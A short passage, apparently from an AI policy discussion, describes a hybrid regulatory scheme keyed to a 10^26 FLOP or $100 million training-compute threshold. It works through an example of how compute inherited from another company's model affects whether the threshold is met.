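They suggest a hybrid as a possible intermediate step. It would regulate all of a company's activities once the company had trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP, or with compute costing at least $100 million. A regulator would then have to count the compute for only one model per company, but would still need a rule for that model's ancestors. If a company added 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP to someone else's model of 6.3 × 10^25, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26, and the hybrid would apply only if the regulator counted the inherited compute.
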